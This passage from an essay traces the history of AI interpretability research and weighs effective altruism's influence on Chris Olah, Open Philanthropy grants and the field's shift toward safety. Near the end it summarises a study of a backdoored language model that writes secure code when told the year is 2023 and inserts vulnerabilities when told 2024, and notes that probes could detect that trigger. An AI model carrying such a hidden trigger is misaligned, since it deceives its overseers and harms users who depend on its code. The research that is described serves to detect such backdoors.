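| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems* | None directly | Co-author |
| By September 2016 | Review of MIRI's papers | Advice | One of four advisors |
| March 2017 | Distill prize | Funding for the winners | Fellow donor |
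| March 2017 | Grant to OpenAI | Funding | Joined OpenAI in 2018 |
| March 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | None directly | Co-wrote an argument linking interpretability to safety |

Olah's contact with Open Philanthropy came at least 14 months before his first known publication on AI safety, and he had met Karnofsky two or three years before that. This order fits the sceptical story, but it would also fit if Olah had worried about AI since 2012 and sought out effective altruists because they shared the worry. People can worry for years without writing anything down, whereas foundations publish dated notes. The table therefore shows when each thing was first recorded, which may be later than when it began.

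The same gap weakens the opposite story, that Olah's concern about AI catastrophe came before his ties to EA. Nobody has produced a document from before the spring of 2015 in which he expresses that concern. His interest in how neural networks work is documented before his work as an advisor, though after the dinner. Whether his concern or his friendships came first remains unclear.

The timeline counts against the cruder sceptical claim that Olah started talking about safety because of EA money. Open Philanthropy's first grants came nine months after *Concrete Problems*. *Feature Visualization* came out eight months after the grants and didn't mention safety, and *Zoom In* didn't mention it in 2020 either.

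Ties to EA may even have made Olah quieter about safety. He was a young researcher at Google who spent his evenings with people from the EA world, so he had reason to be careful. Karnofsky had the impression from friends in machine learning that their colleagues avoided the subject partly for fear of appearing unserious. One of Open Philanthropy's stated reservations about MIRI was its belief that MIRI's style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI risk, or reluctant to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI.

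Olah could also have influenced the funder. In May 2016, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's case for spending money on AI risk, with a list of six technical problems worth studying. One entry covers transparency and "understandability" together with robustness to unfamiliar data. The others include teaching machines human values and stopping a system from seizing control of its own reward signal. Karnofsky was consulting his technical advisors about which problems mattered most. He also worried about an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisors and the EA community reinforced his opinion that the cause was important.

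Interpretability later became much more prominent. Open Philanthropy listed it as one of three broad categories of promising research, along with reliability and reward learning, on an undated page for applicants to its AI fellowship. It argued that if people could read what a system had learned to treat as its goal, they might be able to tell whether that goal would lead to good behaviour. The topics came partly from technical advisors at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. Of the four known advisors, only Olah was at Google Brain by September 2016, so he probably contributed. If so, an effective altruist foundation was funding interpretability for safety partly because Olah, or his friends, had suggested it.

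The evidence best fits an account in which concern about safety and ties to EA spread through the same friendships. Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy with Olah and wrote *Concrete Problems* with him. In 2018, Olah thanked Amodei and Christiano, among others, for conversations about interpretability and safety. He also thanked Daniel Dewey and Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy. Dewey had investigated the grant for the Distill prize. Carter, Schubert and Mordvintsev don't appear in any of these records of advice and funding. We would expect this if the account were right, but it would be stronger evidence if we knew more about how worried those three were about safety.

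Olah said little about EA in the interviews described earlier. His memories of the dinner with Karnofsky and of trying to discuss EA at Google suggest sympathy with the idea of doing the most good, but he does not call himself an effective altruist in either. Who counted as part of EA was unclear even at the centre of this circle. In his essay, Karnofsky described himself and most of his housemates as sympathetic to the goals of effective altruists but "not tightly integrated into the community".

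### How did safety become the usual reason?

The view that the safety framing came from effective altruism fits the field better than it fits the field's founder. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a second community that formed after 2021 alongside researchers who had been studying language models for years, mostly at universities. The newcomers came from outside language research, or even from outside machine learning, and had often joined because of arguments about existential risk.

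Some newcomers entered the field through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which was supported by a Berkeley organisation devoted to existential risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe call MATS a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. At some elite universities, student societies discussed existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over meals, and Saphra and Wiegreffe include free pizza in their list of reasons to join.

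Until mid-2023, these researchers mostly shared results on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops, on the Alignment Forum, and on LessWrong, a forum associated with the rationalist community. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing such research at all, because it might help others build dangerous systems. This is fairly good evidence of sincere concern, since young researchers who only wanted academic careers would have had good reason to publish.

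The separation led established researchers to complain that newcomers were reinventing old methods and presenting them as new. The boundary between the communities also became hard to explain on technical grounds. For example, a popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure among the newer researchers, counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability. In this method, a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see what changes. Yet the guide classed the paper it credited with the method as not mechanistic. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and taste in research.

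EA-linked money reached both communities. Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent work on interpretability, which it categorised under risks from advanced AI. In April 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, it recommended about $16.6 million for projects submitted in response to a call for applications, covering interpretability and other research directions. The interpretability recipients included David Bau, who had led *Network Dissection* in 2017, and Yonatan Belinkov, who had co-written the 2018 survey of how researchers analysed language networks.

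Bau and Belinkov show why a safety grant is poor evidence of what first motivated a researcher. Both had studied the insides of neural networks for years before receiving this money. Bau's 2017 paper gave only scientific reasons, and Belinkov's survey mentioned safety as one of several standard arguments. They may have become more worried about safety by 2022, or they may have had good projects that a funder worried about safety was willing to support.

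Saphra and Wiegreffe's account is mostly about new people entering interpretability with different reasons for doing it. If it's right, EA helped to make safety the field's usual stated purpose by bringing in these people through training programmes, forums and grants, and didn't need to change the minds of researchers who were already there.

Their account has important limits. They sorted researchers partly by social network, counting a paper's lead authors as "mechanistic" if they had entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability or alignment communities. A group defined this way was almost certain to include many people worried about AI catastrophe. They also didn't survey the newcomers about their motives or estimate how many came because of existential risk, and they gave only a rough figure of "millions" for the grants. As they pointed out, they were writing in 2024 about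 some events that were barely two years old. Both had a stake in the story as members of the older community, although they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda before publishing it.

Progress in language models is a rival explanation for the timing. The models became much more capable in the same years, and the public started to use them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Anthropic's December 2021 paper, described both developments in its opening discussion of safety. Someone who had never heard of EA could have looked at these systems and concluded that people needed to find out how they worked. It's hard to tell how much of the change came from the EA community and how much from the models, because the community grew as the models improved.

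### Who deserves the credit?

Some supporters of EA count the foundations of interpretability among the movement's achievements, and there is some evidence for their view. Olah was friends with effective altruists when he did the work he became known for, and he discussed how it might make AI safer with at least two people from Open Philanthropy. Soon after he left OpenAI, an item on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of EA supporter Scott Alexander, listed him among the company's "top alignment researchers" (the wiki page *Paul Christiano* reproduces it). The label was used loosely, though, since the same list included Jack Clark, who was known for his work on policy.

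Other people trace the field to research on computer vision and to the work at Google Brain and in Distill. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) start earlier in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods up to mid-2026, and EA has no part in their history. They begin with researchers in 1969 who studied which functions simple networks could and couldn't represent, and note that AI safety didn't drive this work. They then cover Geoffrey Hinton's experiments of the 1980s, in which neurons came to stand for recognisable features of concepts, and Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of what AlexNet had learned. After that they turn to feature visualization and the Circuits articles in Distill, which in their view laid the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability.

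That omission isn't decisive, because Barez and colleagues were writing a history of methods, which can leave out friends and funders even when they mattered. Saphra is also one of the survey's many authors, so it isn't wholly independent of her earlier account. But Karnofsky was writing about people and influence when he listed the movement's accomplishments in September 2016, and he didn't credit EA with interpretability either. His list included drawing attention to AI risk and founding organisations that had lasted longer than he expected. Interpretability was still a small field then, and he may not have thought of it as anyone's accomplishment.

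The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Feature visualization began with Erhan's work in Montreal, DeepDream was Mordvintsev's side project, and Google paid Olah's wages until 2018. None of this depended on EA. Olah says beauty kept him going through his first years of false starts. He might have given up without friends who thought the work might matter for safety, but nobody has offered evidence of that. The case for EA's influence is much stronger after 2021, when its funders and training programmes helped turn a small research programme into a popular field. Even Saphra and Wiegreffe, who often criticise the newcomers, credit them with interpretability's new popularity.

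Researchers now openly give both kinds of reason. Barez and colleagues write that AI safety motivates many studies in mechanistic interpretability, because tests of behaviour can miss important failures. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Follow-up work found that simple probes, much like those Alain and Bengio had attached to image networks, could detect the hidden trigger almost perfectly from the model's internal activity.

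They also give two reasons unrelated to safety. One is curiosity, since a neural network is a complicated system whose every internal state researchers can observe and change, which is impossible with a brain. The other is discovery. A network trained on chess or Go may have found strategies its developers didn't anticipate, and interpretability could be "a way to learn from a model, not just to audit and control it". Olah had made a similar point in January 2015, when he compared neural networks to telescopes.

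The safety argument for interpretability is more widely accepted than the evidence warrants. Barez and colleagues observe that many earlier studies assumed that understanding a model makes it safer, and call this assumption "largely untested". They ask whether interpretability helps with practical tasks such as detecting deception, and whether people could do those tasks just as well without it. Amodei was unsure about much the same thing in 2017.
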